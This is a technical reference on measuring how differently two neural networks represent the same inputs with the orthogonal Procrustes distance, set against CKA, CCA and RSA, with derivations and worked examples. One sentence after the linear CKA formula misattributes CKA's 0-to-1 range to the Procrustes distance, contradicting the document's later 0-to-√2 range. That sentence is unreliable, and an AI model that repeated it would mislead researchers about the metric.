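# Comparing neural network representations with the orthogonal Procrustes distance

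## Why two networks' activations must be aligned before they are compared

The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how differently two neural networks represent the same set of inputs. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers it produces, called activations, hold what the network has extracted from its input so far. Researchers compare activations to learn, for instance, whether two networks of the same design develop the same internal description after starting from different random weights, or which layer of a shallow network corresponds to which layer of a deep one. Two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates, so the Procrustes method first rotates one network's activations to bring them as close as possible to the other's, then measures the difference that remains.

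### Representations and their arbitrary coordinates

To obtain a representation, a researcher feeds m inputs, such as photographs, to the network and records the activation of each of the n neurons in one layer. These activations form a matrix X with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is a point in n-dimensional space, so a representation is also a cloud of m labelled points. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) uses this layout. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) puts neurons in the rows, so its formulas are transposed relative to the ones here.

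If two networks receive the same photographs in the same order, row 5 of each activation matrix describes the same photograph, but the neurons in column 5 have no such correspondence. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes, and only the random starting weights determine which neuron ends up in which position.

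An orthogonal matrix Q is a square matrix with Q^T Q = I. Multiplying the activation matrix X by Q rotates or reflects the cloud of points without changing any length or angle; permutations of the neurons are a special case. If the next layer multiplies X by a weight matrix W, then replacing X with XQ and W with Q^T W gives the same product, XQQ^T W = XW. The network's outputs do not change, so neither does any training loss that depends only on the outputs. Kornblith et al. (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also argue that if the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians, then training with a fixed rotation applied to the activations gives the same distribution of training runs as training without it.

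Treating rotated activations as equivalent is somewhat harder to justify than treating permuted ones as equivalent. Many layers apply a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each neuron separately. Permuting the neurons before this step gives the same result as permuting them afterward, but this is not true of rotations in general, so a layer may be unable to produce the rotated version of its own activations. In some representations, the axes also have meanings. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the example of word embeddings built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", where treating a rotated copy as equivalent makes no sense.

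### A two-neuron example

For example, two networks with two neurons each could process the same four photographs. In the first network, neuron 1 tracks brightness and neuron 2 tracks the shape of the main object. The second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order.

| Photograph | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
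| Dark | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Round object | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Angular object | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, written ||X||, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here ||X|| = √20, about 4.47, and the entry-by-entry distance ||X − Y|| is √40, about 6.32. A dead layer that output zero for every photograph would be at distance 4.47 from X, so it would be closer to X than Y is, even though Y is an exact copy of X with the neurons relabelled. Williams and colleagues make the same objection for any permutation of any representation.

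Searching over relabellings would fix this case, but not one where the first network's points are rotated by 45 degrees. That rotation moves the bright photograph from (3, 0) to about (2.12, 2.12), spreading brightness equally over both neurons. No reordering of columns recovers (3, 0), although every distance between photographs is unchanged.

### The orthogonal Procrustes problem

The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the rotation or reflection of one cloud of points that brings it closest to another, where each point has a fixed partner. With X and Y of the same shape, and in the form that *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) uses, it reads:

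minimise ||X − YQ||² over all n by n matrices Q with Q^T Q = I.

The Procrustes distance is the square root of the minimum, and the alignment rotation is the minimising Q. In the example, the Q that swaps the two columns of Y gives a distance of zero.

Because Q is orthogonal, it can only rotate or reflect the cloud of activations, so any difference in the cloud's shape still contributes to the distance. If Q could be any matrix, the problem would become ordinary linear regression, which can stretch some directions and flatten others to improve the fit. Regression also gives a different score when the two networks are swapped, as Williams and colleagues point out.

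One singular value decomposition solves the problem exactly. It factors any matrix M as UΣV^T, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries, called the singular values. Applying M to a vector therefore rotates it, stretches it along the axes by the singular values, and rotates it again. The Frobenius norm of M is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and the nuclear norm, ||M||_*, is the sum of the singular values.

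The nuclear norm gives weak directions much more weight than the squared Frobenius norm does. For the networks above, the matrix X^T Y, which holds the dot product of each neuron in one network with each neuron in the other, has singular values 18 (brightness) and 2 (shape). Shape contributes a tenth of the nuclear norm but only about 1% of the squared Frobenius norm. Kornblith and colleagues observe that the Procrustes problem leads to the nuclear norm of this matrix, while their own measure uses the squared Frobenius norm.

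### Measures that avoid the alignment

There is a way to compare representations without finding Q. The Gram matrix XX^T is an m by m table of dot products between the network's responses to each pair of inputs. A rotation leaves it alone, since (XQ)(XQ)^T = XQQ^T X^T = XX^T, and the two networks in the example have identical Gram matrices. Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA), the measure that Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks, is the cosine between two such tables. For matrices whose columns have mean zero,

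linear CKA = ||Y^T X||² / (||X^T X|| ||Y^T Y||).

The orthogonal Procrustes distance ranges from 0 to 1. It stays the same when the activations are rotated, reflected or all rescaled by the same factor, but changes when one direction becomes stronger or weaker relative to another.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and works similarly. For each network, the researcher fills a table with the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs, keeps the m(m − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal, and correlates the two lists. The measures used within and between the tables determine which transformations affect the result. If the tables use Euclidean distance, rotations have no effect. The original version, as Klabunde and colleagues describe it, uses Pearson correlation between activation patterns inside each table and Spearman's rank correlation between the tables. That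 version is unaffected by rescaling but not by rotation, because Pearson correlation subtracts each input's average activation across neurons, and a rotation changes that average.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works on the columns instead. It looks for a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs, and records the correlation ρ_1. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has n correlations. The usual summary is their mean,

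mean CCA = (ρ_1 + … + ρ_n) / n,

and some authors average the squares. Because the weights are free, CCA ignores every invertible linear change of coordinates, including one that makes a faint direction a thousand times stronger.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) tries to bring some of that information about strength back. It replaces the plain mean with a weighted one,

PWCCA = Σ α_i ρ_i / Σ α_i, with α_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, x_j⟩|,

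where h_i is the i-th weighted sum of X's neurons and x_j is the j-th column of X. A correlation therefore counts for more when its direction accounts for much of the activity in X. The weights come from X alone, so the score depends on the order of the two networks, and rotating X can change it.

A third network, Z, shows the difference. It is identical to X except that its shape neuron has values 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1. In the table below, a score of 0 means identical for the two distances, and 1 means identical for the other measures.

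| Measure | X and Y (neurons swapped) | X and Z (shape neuron tripled) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-by-entry distance | 6.32 | 2.83 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 2.83 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 1 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | 1 | 0 |

The RSA score drops to zero because four photographs give only six pairs, and the closest pair in X becomes one of the two furthest apart in Z. With a realistic number of inputs, the ranks would be more stable.

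Researchers disagree about whether X and Z should count as the same. As with rotations, replacing X with XA and W with A^{-1}W leaves the outputs unchanged for any invertible matrix A. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a measure should therefore ignore all such changes. Kornblith and colleagues gave three arguments against this. First, gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions, so a stretched representation does not train like the original. Second, networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions along which the points vary most), which suggests that the strength of a direction carries information. Third, they proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs (for example, 768 neurons tested on 500 sentences) and both matrices have full rank, then some invertible A turns X exactly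 into Y, so a measure that ignores A must give every such pair the same score.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also reports a test on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, trained from different random starts. The test used each measure to match every layer to its counterpart in another copy. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for PWCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA. On Transformers, the architecture behind language models, the gap closed and in places reversed. For activations recorded after the normalisation step, PWCCA scored 88.5% and linear CKA 78.6%. The evidence for preserving the relative strength of directions in the activations was therefore strong for the image network but mixed for Transformers. The test did not include the Procrustes distance, which also preserves relative strength.

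### From factor analysis to neural networks

The mathematics is much older than the networks. Gower (2008), in *The biological stimulus to multidimensional data analysis*, dates the singular value decomposition to the 1880s and CCA to a 1936 paper by Harold Hotelling. The Procrustes problem arose in factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few underlying factors. Two studies may find the same factors in differently rotated form. Hurley and Cattell named the problem in 1962 after Procrustes, a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed, as *Physics-informed dynamic mode decomposition (piDMD)* (2021) retells it. The orthogonal problem doesn't allow stretching, so the name fits the wider family of Procrustes problems better.

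Green solved a restricted version of the orthogonal Procrustes problem in 1952, for matrices of full column rank, and Schönemann removed the restriction in 1966. According to Crosilla's *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, Schönemann and Carroll added a shift and a uniform scaling in 1970, Gower and ten Berge extended the method to more than two matrices later that decade, and it became a popular tool for the statistical study of shape.

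The orthogonal Procrustes method came to neural networks through work on translation. Word vectors are lists of numbers, learned from text, that place words with similar uses near each other. In *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (2017), Smith, Turban and colleagues argued that the linear map from one language's vectors to another's should be orthogonal, and computed it with a singular value decomposition. On a test from English to Italian, the share of words whose top-ranked candidate was correct rose from 34% with an earlier linear map to 43%, though part of this gain came from a new rule for choosing among candidates. The researchers also reached 40% without an expert dictionary, using only character strings that occur in both languages as the matched pairs.

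Researchers comparing whole networks mostly overlooked the orthogonal Procrustes method. Ding and colleagues note that the 2017 and 2018 papers that introduced CCA and PWCCA to the field do not mention it. Kornblith and colleagues state the Procrustes problem and its solution in an appendix, where they note that Smith's group had found the method to outperform CCA on word vectors.

Two papers drew attention to the Procrustes distance in 2021. Ding and colleagues noted that popular measures give conflicting results, and tested each against how networks behave. They argued that a good measure responds to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignores changes that do not, and the Procrustes distance did consistently well by that standard. Williams and colleagues wanted to survey collections of thousands of networks, artificial and biological, using standard tools for clustering and classification.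 Many of those tools assume a true metric, meaning a distance that is symmetric, is zero only for equivalent items and obeys the triangle inequality, so the team developed a family of such metrics that includes the Procrustes distance.

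## Preparing the activations

Before solving for a rotation, a researcher has to choose the inputs, decide whether to subtract means and rescale, and make the two matrices compatible in shape. Each choice excludes some differences from the distance, so two studies can report Procrustes distances that measure different things. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) compared code for CKA from five repositories and found that such choices can greatly change the score, which is also a risk with Procrustes code.

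### Inputs and token positions

Both networks must receive the same inputs in the same order, because the rotation acts on columns and cannot correct a mismatch between rows. Suppose a researcher feeds the four photographs from the earlier example to the first network twice, swapping the two brightness photographs with the two shape photographs the second time. The distance between the two sets of activations is then 4, almost as large as the network's distance from a dead layer (4.47).

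The choice of inputs also affects the scores. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues describe work in which using inputs from a different data distribution significantly changed Procrustes and CKA scores, although scores on familiar and unfamiliar data stayed correlated. They also describe how CKA overestimates the similarity of networks that rely on different features when those features occur together in the inputs. For example, one network may rely on hair and another on eyes, but photographs of faces always contain both. The Procrustes calculation does not correct for this either.

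Language models produce one activation vector per token (a word or part of a word). Two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so their token-level rows do not match up. The usual remedy is to use one vector per text. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) used the vector of the token that feeds the final classifier. For BERT this token is a special marker at the start of the text, and for SmolLM2, which predicts the next token, it is the last token. They also ran the comparison with mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all tokens and so gives the other tokens more direct influence. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a block of layers, they recorded activations only where no connection bypassed the recording point, because otherwise they would have captured only part of the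 representation.

Mean pooling has two known problems. The first is that one token can dominate the average. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that pooling over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random ones. This happened because a single early token had very large activations, so the study excluded the first position. The second problem is that the pooled vector depends on the length of the text. According to *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), token vectors tend to share a common direction, and averaging over more tokens shrinks the part specific to each text, roughly as one over the square root of the token count. Centring removes the common direction, but short texts still tend to lie further from the mean than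 long ones, so they have more influence on the distance.

### Centring

Centring subtracts from each column its mean over the inputs, so the distance ignores any constant that a network adds to a neuron's activation for every input. This is usually reasonable because the next layer's bias can cancel such constants. Adding a vector b to every row changes the product with the next weight matrix W by the same vector, b^T W, in every row.

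Williams and colleagues call centring typical but not strictly required. Ding and colleagues also centre, but they describe subtracting the mean from each column of a matrix whose rows are neurons. Taken literally, that would subtract each input's average across neurons, which changes when the activations rotate. The correct mean to subtract is each neuron's average over inputs.

Centring is wrong when the position of the cloud relative to the origin matters. It preserves the distances between vectors but changes their angles and dot products, and search systems often rank documents by the dot product of each document vector with the query vector. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studies alignment for such systems, and its guarantee on how well two sets of vectors align does not require centring. One application is to models such as CLIP, which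 place images and text in a shared space. Image and text vectors cluster in separate regions, and this gap makes searches over a mixture of the two less accurate. A researcher who centred the image and caption vectors separately would remove the gap before measuring it.

### Scale

After centring, most researchers divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, so that ||X|| = ||Y|| = 1. The distance then doesn't depend on the overall size of either matrix, and its square lies between 0 and 2. Without this step, the distance has no upper limit and is called the Procrustes size-and-shape distance, a term from statistical shape analysis. The angular Procrustes distance doesn't depend on size either, because its formula divides by the norms.

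Removing size makes the distance between X and 2X zero. If size is kept, that distance is ||X||, or 4.47 in the example, which is also the distance from X to a dead layer, where every activation is zero.

Keeping size makes sense when the two sets of activations have comparable units, as when a researcher wants to know whether one network's activations grow during training. Between unrelated networks, a difference in size can dominate the distance. The size-and-shape distance is at least the difference between the two norms and at most √(||X||² + ||Y||²). If the norms are 100 and 10, the distance must fall between 90 and 100.5, whatever the networks represent.

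Some researchers also rescale each row to length one, which discards information about how strongly the network responds to each input. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) compares models that turn scientific articles into vectors. It scales each article's vector to length one, centres the columns, and then computes the angular distance. Rescaling suits vectors that people will compare by cosine similarity, which ignores length.

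The order of the steps affects the result. The table compares X with three altered copies: one with 4 added to the brightness neuron's activation for every photograph, one with all activations doubled, and Z from the previous section, in which the shape neuron's activations are tripled.

| Compared with X | No preparation | Centred | Centred, then norm 1 | Rows to length 1, centred, then norm 1 |
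|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness neuron plus 4 | 8.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| All activations doubled | 4.47 | 4.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Z (shape neuron tripled) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.46 | 0 |

Rescaling the rows first makes Z identical to X, because each photograph in the example activates only one neuron. It also stops centring from undoing the added constant. With 4 added, the bright and dark photographs have activations (7, 0) and (1, 0). Rescaling to length one turns both into (1, 0), which removes the difference between them before centring.

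Rescaling the columns so that every neuron has the same variance may seem useful when a few neurons have very large activations. Cárdenas Piepereit compared two small language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, and found a Procrustes similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 for the trained models and 0.95 for untrained ones with random weights. A measure based only on which inputs are nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with the trained models more similar than the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversed Procrustes result to a few neurons with very large activations in the trained models. The comparison covers only one pair of models and a small set of words, and the explanation is inferred from related work, but the result shows that a Procrustes score could be badly misleading if the activations aren't examined.

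Column rescaling is a poor fit for the Procrustes distance because its effect depends on the choice of axes. If a second network's activations are a copy of X rotated by 45 degrees, the distance between the two matrices should be 0, but rescaling every column of both to length one raises it to 0.65. Rescaling stretches X, whose two neurons have unequal variances, but it doesn't change the shape of the rotated copy, because the rotation has already given its two neurons equal variance.

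### Layers of different widths

The expression X − YQ requires X and Y to have the same number of columns, but networks often differ in width. Zero-padding adds columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, which preserves its geometry because all lengths, distances and dot products stay the same. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses zero-padding to prepare representations for Procrustes alignment.

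The alternative is to reduce the wider matrix by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the largest principal components. For example, a third network could have a single neuron, identical to the brightness neuron in X. With zero-padding, its distance from X is √2, about 1.41, which is the size of the missing shape neuron. If the researcher reduces X to one principal component, this removes the shape neuron and the distance is 0.

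The discarded directions can hold information that the network uses. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, smallest first, and trained a simple classifier to predict the sentiment of sentences from the rest. Accuracy fell from 80% to 75% with about 55% of the components deleted, and to 70% with about 85% deleted.

PCA is still useful when the raw matrices are very wide or noisy. Williams and colleagues reduced recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain to 100 principal components each, which made the matrices the same width even though the number of recorded neurons differed between regions. They had to leave out regions with fewer than 100 neurons.

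A researcher who wants only the distance needs neither method. As Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out, the formula

squared Procrustes distance = ||X||² + ||Y||² − 2||X^T Y||_*

works for any two widths. If X has 512 neurons and Y has 768, then X^T Y is a 512 by 768 matrix, and its singular values add up as usual. Padding X would only add rows of zeros to this matrix and zeros to its list of singular values, so the answer is the same.

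Width affects the size of the activations, and neither padding nor the formula corrects for this. If a network contains every neuron of X twice, a rotation can combine each pair of duplicates into one neuron that is √2 times as strong and leave the other at zero. The network's size-and-shape distance from X is therefore 1.85, although it contains no information that X lacks. Dividing by the norm reduces the distance to 0, which is a good reason to remove scale when widths differ.

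### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer in an image network applies the same filters at every position of the image. For each image, it produces an h by w grid of positions with c channels, one per filter. The researcher has to arrange these numbers in a matrix.

Flattening gives each image one row with hwc entries, so the rotation can mix any position with any other. Williams and colleagues object that this ignores the spatial structure of the layer. They demonstrated the problem on three versions of a toy dataset of stacked handwritten digits, one with the digits intact, one with the digits moved, and one with the pixels scrambled. Scrambling every image in the same way only reorders the columns of the flattened matrix, which is an orthogonal transformation, so the flattened distance treats scrambled and intact images as equivalent.

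Their convolutional metric allows any rotation of the channels but only shifts of the grid, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite one. Under this metric, the moved digits in the toy case are equivalent to the originals, and both differ from the scrambled ones. Trying every shift is slow. When the team did so for three layers of a pair of networks trained on small colour photographs, the best shifts were usually close to zero, so they dropped the shifts and rotated only the channels.

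To compute this simpler version, the researcher stacks all positions of all images as rows, which gives a matrix with mhw rows and c columns, and proceeds as usual. The running times are:

| Method | Matrix | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked positions, channels rotated | mhw by c | O(mhwc² + c³) |
| Stacked positions, all shifts tried | mhw by c, for each shift | O(mh²w²c² + hwc³) |
| Flattened | m by hwc | O(mh²w²c² + h³w³c³) |

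With 10,000 images, a 16 by 16 grid and 256 channels, flattening takes nearly 2,000 times as many operations as stacking, ignoring constant factors. The rotation matrix for the flattened activations would have more than four billion entries.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) also aligns only the channels, on the grounds that a measure should ignore the order of channels but not the order of positions.

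Stacking has two drawbacks. Both grids must have the same height and width for their rows to correspond, so Williams and colleagues enlarged the smaller grid by linear interpolation. Centring also subtracts only one mean per channel, taken over all images and positions, so it doesn't remove an average spatial pattern, such as stronger activity at the centre of every image.

Without shifts, two networks that encode the same content one position apart will look different. *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related objection to measures that compare pairs of images position by position, which can rate two photographs of the same object as dissimilar only because the object has moved. This objection applies more to RSA and to flattened representations, where the distances between whole images matter. With stacked positions, the Procrustes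 distance compares two networks' responses to the same photograph, so the object is in the same place for both.

### Matching single neurons instead of rotating

The Procrustes distance cannot show whether two networks have the same neurons, for instance whether both contain a neuron that detects vertical edges. It ignores rotations, and a rotation can create such a neuron by mixing others. Khosla and Williams show this with AlexNet, an early image network whose first layer contains recognisable edge detectors. When they applied a random rotation to its 64 filters, the edge detectors almost completely disappeared, yet the Procrustes distance between the two versions is zero.

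Permutation matching, also called permutation Procrustes, replaces the rotation with a reordering of the neurons:

permutation distance = min ||X − YΠ|| over all permutation matrices Π.

Finding the best of the n! orderings is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in O(n³) time. Including the time to compute X^T Y, the total is O(mn² + n³), the same as for the rotation. Since every permutation matrix is orthogonal, the permutation distance is never smaller than the Procrustes distance. Between X and its copy rotated by 45 degrees, the Procrustes distance is 0 and the permutation distance is 3.42.

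The stricter distance is appropriate if the individual axes are meaningful. ReLU gives a reason to think they are. Klabunde and colleagues explain that the only invertible linear changes that can be applied before or after ReLU with the same result are permutations combined with a positive rescaling of each neuron. Rescaling columns therefore fits naturally with permutation matching, although it conflicts with free rotation.

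Khosla and Williams also tested whether different networks share the same axes. They took two image networks trained from different random initializations, gradually rotated the activations of one towards a random orientation, and measured how well its neurons matched those of the other. The match was best before any rotation and declined steadily as the rotation grew. This held in early and late layers, between two different architectures, and between networks trained on different datasets. Individual neurons are therefore partly reproducible, at least in convolutional image networks, and the Procrustes distance discards that information.

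Permutation matching requires networks of equal width. Pairing each neuron in X with its most similar neuron in Y works for unequal widths, but it can make a wide network look similar to very different networks. In an example from Khosla and Williams, X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, and a third network contains all six of their neurons. This pairing gives X and Y each a perfect score of 1 with the third network, and a score of 0 with each other.

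Their soft matching distance lets neurons split their matches instead. Each of the n_x neurons in X has a share of 1/n_x to distribute among the neurons of Y, and each of the n_y neurons in Y must receive a total of 1/n_y. If P_ij is the share that goes from neuron i to neuron j, with activations x_i and y_j over the inputs, then

soft matching distance = min √(Σ P_ij ||x_i − y_j||²) over all valid P.

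In the six-neuron example, the matching correlation score gives X and Y a similarity of 0.5 with the larger network. When the widths are equal, the best P is a permutation, and the soft matching distance is the permutation distance divided by √n. The computation takes O(n³ log n) time.

Unlike zero-padding, the soft matching distance matches every neuron to neurons in the other network. The soft matching distance between X and the network with only a brightness neuron is 3.16, because X's shape neuron has to be matched to the brightness neuron. Zero-padding compares the shape neuron with a column of zeros instead.

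Neuron matching can also understate what two networks share. Networks often store several features in overlapping groups of neurons (superposition), and two networks may mix the same features differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), which uses the soft matching score, argues that these differences can hide agreement between networks. A large permutation distance alongside a small Procrustes distance therefore suggests that the two networks arrange their inputs in nearly the same shape but divide that shape among their neurons differently.

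## Solving for the best rotation

Once the activations are prepared and X and Y both have n columns, the next step is to find the alignment rotation, the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ||X − YQ||. The singular value decomposition of X^T Y gives both the best Q and the distance, so no search is necessary, even though Q has 589,824 entries for a layer of 768 neurons.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation uses the trace of a square matrix, written tr, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix A equals tr(A^T A), and tr(AB) = tr(BA) whenever both products are square. Expanding the squared distance gives

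||X − YQ||² = ||X||² + ||YQ||² − 2 tr(X^T YQ).

A rotation leaves lengths unchanged, so ||YQ|| = ||Y||, and Q affects only the last term. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising tr(X^T YQ), the sum over all inputs of the dot product between the first network's activations and the second network's rotated activations.

Now let X^T Y = USV^T be the singular value decomposition, with singular values σ_1 ≥ … ≥ σ_n ≥ 0 on the diagonal of S. Substituting this and moving U to the end of the product gives

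tr(X^T YQ) = tr(USV^T Q) = tr(SV^T QU) = tr(SZ) = σ_1 z_11 + … + σ_n z_nn, where Z = V^T QU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. Its columns have length one, so none of its entries can exceed 1. Since the singular values are non-negative, the trace is at most σ_1 + … + σ_n, and it reaches that bound when Z is the identity matrix. Solving V^T QU = I for Q gives the alignment rotation:

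Q = VU^T.

The maximum is the nuclear norm of X^T Y, so

d² = ||X||² + ||Y||² − 2||X^T Y||_*.

*A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall, 2019) starts from the same bound on the diagonal entries and extends it to the harder problem that forbids reflections.

### A worked example

Suppose two new networks receive the four photographs from the earlier example. The first responds twice as strongly to brightness as to shape, and the second does the reverse. They also use different neurons for the two features, and the second network's shape neuron has the opposite sign.

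| Photograph | X | Y | YQ | X − YQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dark | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Round object | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Angular object | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, 1) |

Every column has mean zero, so the data need no centring, and ||X||² = ||Y||² = 10. Writing matrices row by row, the product is

X^T Y = [[0, 4], [−4, 0]].

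For example, the 4 in the top right is the dot product of the first column of X with the second column of Y, 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 4. Both diagonal entries are zero, so the trace is zero and the squared difference without alignment is 10 + 10 = 20.

This matrix is 4 times a quarter turn, so both singular values are 4. One valid decomposition is U = I, S = 4I and V^T = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], which gives

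Q = VU^T = [[0, −1], [1, 0]].

Multiplying by this Q turns each row of Y clockwise by 90 degrees (fourth column of the table). The nuclear norm is 4 + 4 = 8, so d² = 10 + 10 − 16 = 4 and the Procrustes distance is 2. The four differences in the last column each have length 1, so their squared lengths also sum to 4. The cosine is 8/10 = 0.8, and the angle is about 0.64 radians, or 37 degrees.

In two dimensions, we can easily check every alternative. A rotation that differs from the best one by an angle φ gives a squared distance of 20 − 16 cos φ, which ranges from 4 to 36. Every reflection gives 20, so none improves on leaving Y where it is.

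### Pseudocode and running time

The whole calculation takes a few lines:

```
subtract each column's mean from X and Y
divide X and Y by their Frobenius norms    (optional)
M = X^T Y
U, S, V^T = singular value decomposition of M
d_squared = ||X||² + ||Y||² − 2 × (sum of the singular values)
Q = V U^T
check that ||X − YQ||² equals d_squared, up to rounding
```

Forming M takes about mn² multiplications and decomposing it takes a multiple of n³, so the total is O(mn² + n³), as Williams and colleagues report. With 10,000 inputs and 768 neurons, mn² is about 5.9 billion and n³ is about 0.45 billion. Doubling the number of inputs doubles only the first term.

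When the two representations are nearly identical, the formula subtracts two almost equal numbers. Rounding can make the result slightly negative, so code should replace negative values with zero before taking the square root. In single precision, rounding can also hide distances below roughly a thousandth of the matrices' norms. Computing ||X − YQ|| directly avoids that subtraction. The computed cosine can also be slightly above 1, where the angle is undefined, so code should cap it at 1.

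SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has an orthogonal_procrustes function that returns the rotation and the sum of the singular values. Its first argument is the matrix to rotate and its second is the target, so the call in the notation used here is orthogonal_procrustes(Y, X). The function does not centre or rescale the data.

### Transposition errors

The most common mistake is to use UV^T instead of VU^T. UV^T is the transpose of the correct matrix, so it turns the points in the opposite direction and is the best rotation of X onto Y, not Y onto X. Applied to Y in the example, it sends the bright photograph to (−1, 0) and the round object to (0, −2). The squared distance is then 36, which is worse than the 20 without alignment and is the largest value that any orthogonal matrix can produce.

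This mistake appears in print. Lemma 1 in Williams and colleagues' paper decomposes X^T Y as USV^T and gives the solution as UV^T, although the proof below it correctly ends with VU^T. *Multiple structure alignment and consensus identification for proteins* has the same error in a formula for superimposing molecules. In both cases the error affects only the rotation. Computing the distance from the nuclear norm still gives the right number, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values.

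A test can miss this error if the correct Q is symmetric, because UV^T and VU^T are then equal. This happens whenever the second network is a copy of the first with two neurons swapped, as in the first example in this reference, where both formulas give a distance of zero. SciPy's documentation demonstrates its function by reversing the order of a matrix's columns, which also makes Q symmetric. A quarter turn is a better test because its matrix is not symmetric.

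Correct formulas also look different across sources. *Geometric Stability* (2026) rotates Y onto X but decomposes Y^T X, which swaps the roles of U and V. Maystre and colleagues, Lawrence and colleagues, and Weisstein's *Orthogonal Procrustes Problem* all put inputs in columns and multiply by the rotation on the left. The table writes all of these formulas with Y as the matrix being rotated.

| Inputs in | Quantity to minimise | Product to decompose as USV^T | Best Q | Source |
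|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | \|\|X − YQ\|\| | X^T Y | VU^T | Williams and colleagues (proof) |
| Rows | \|\|X − YQ\|\| | Y^T X | UV^T | *Geometric Stability* |
| Columns | \|\|X − QY\|\| | XY^T | UV^T | Maystre and colleagues; Weisstein |
| Columns | \|\|X − QY\|\| | YX^T | VU^T | Lawrence and colleagues |

Many SVD routines, including NumPy's, return V^T rather than V. Code that treats the returned matrix as V will compute the wrong rotation even if the formula is correct.

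Ding and colleagues make a different error, which changes the distance. They put neurons in rows, so their matrices are A = X^T and B = Y^T, but they write the nuclear norm as ||A^T B||_*. A^T B then equals XY^T, which has one row and one column per input. In the example, its singular values are 8 and 2 (the other two are zero), so the formula gives 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 = 0, and two networks with visibly different geometry appear identical.

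The zero arises because the nuclear norm of XY^T gives the solution to a problem in which the rotation mixes inputs rather than neurons. In the example, the rows of Y are the rows of X in a different order, so this rotation can match the bright photograph in X with the angular object in Y, and so on for the other rows, leaving no difference. The product should be AB^T, which has one row and one column per neuron. Ding and colleagues use AB^T in the formula for linear CKA in the same section of their paper, which suggests that the other version is a misprint. *Extrinsic Calibration of Camera Networks Using a Sphere* contains a similar slip, using A^T B in a problem where the rotation multiplies A on the left.

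Checking the size of the product catches this error whenever the numbers of inputs and neurons differ. For 10,000 inputs and 768 neurons, the correct matrix is 768 by 768, and the wrong one is 10,000 by 10,000.

### Squared, plain and angular forms

Researchers report the result in several forms. If both matrices have norm 1, all of them depend only on the cosine

cos θ = ||X^T Y||_* / (||X|| ||Y||),

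and the formula for the squared distance becomes d² = 2 − 2 cos θ. Geometrically, X and the rotated Y are then two points on a sphere of radius 1. The Procrustes distance is the length of the straight line between them, and the angular Procrustes distance θ is the length of the arc along the surface. The two are almost equal when the points are close.

The table gives the values for the worked example after dividing each matrix by √10.

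| Form | Formula | Worked example | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Procrustes distance | 2 − 2 cos θ | 0.40 | 0 to 2 |
| Procrustes distance | √(2 − 2 cos θ) | 0.63 | 0 to √2 |
| Angular Procrustes distance | θ | 0.64 | 0 to π/2 |
| Cosine (1 means identical) | cos θ | 0.80 | 0 to 1 |
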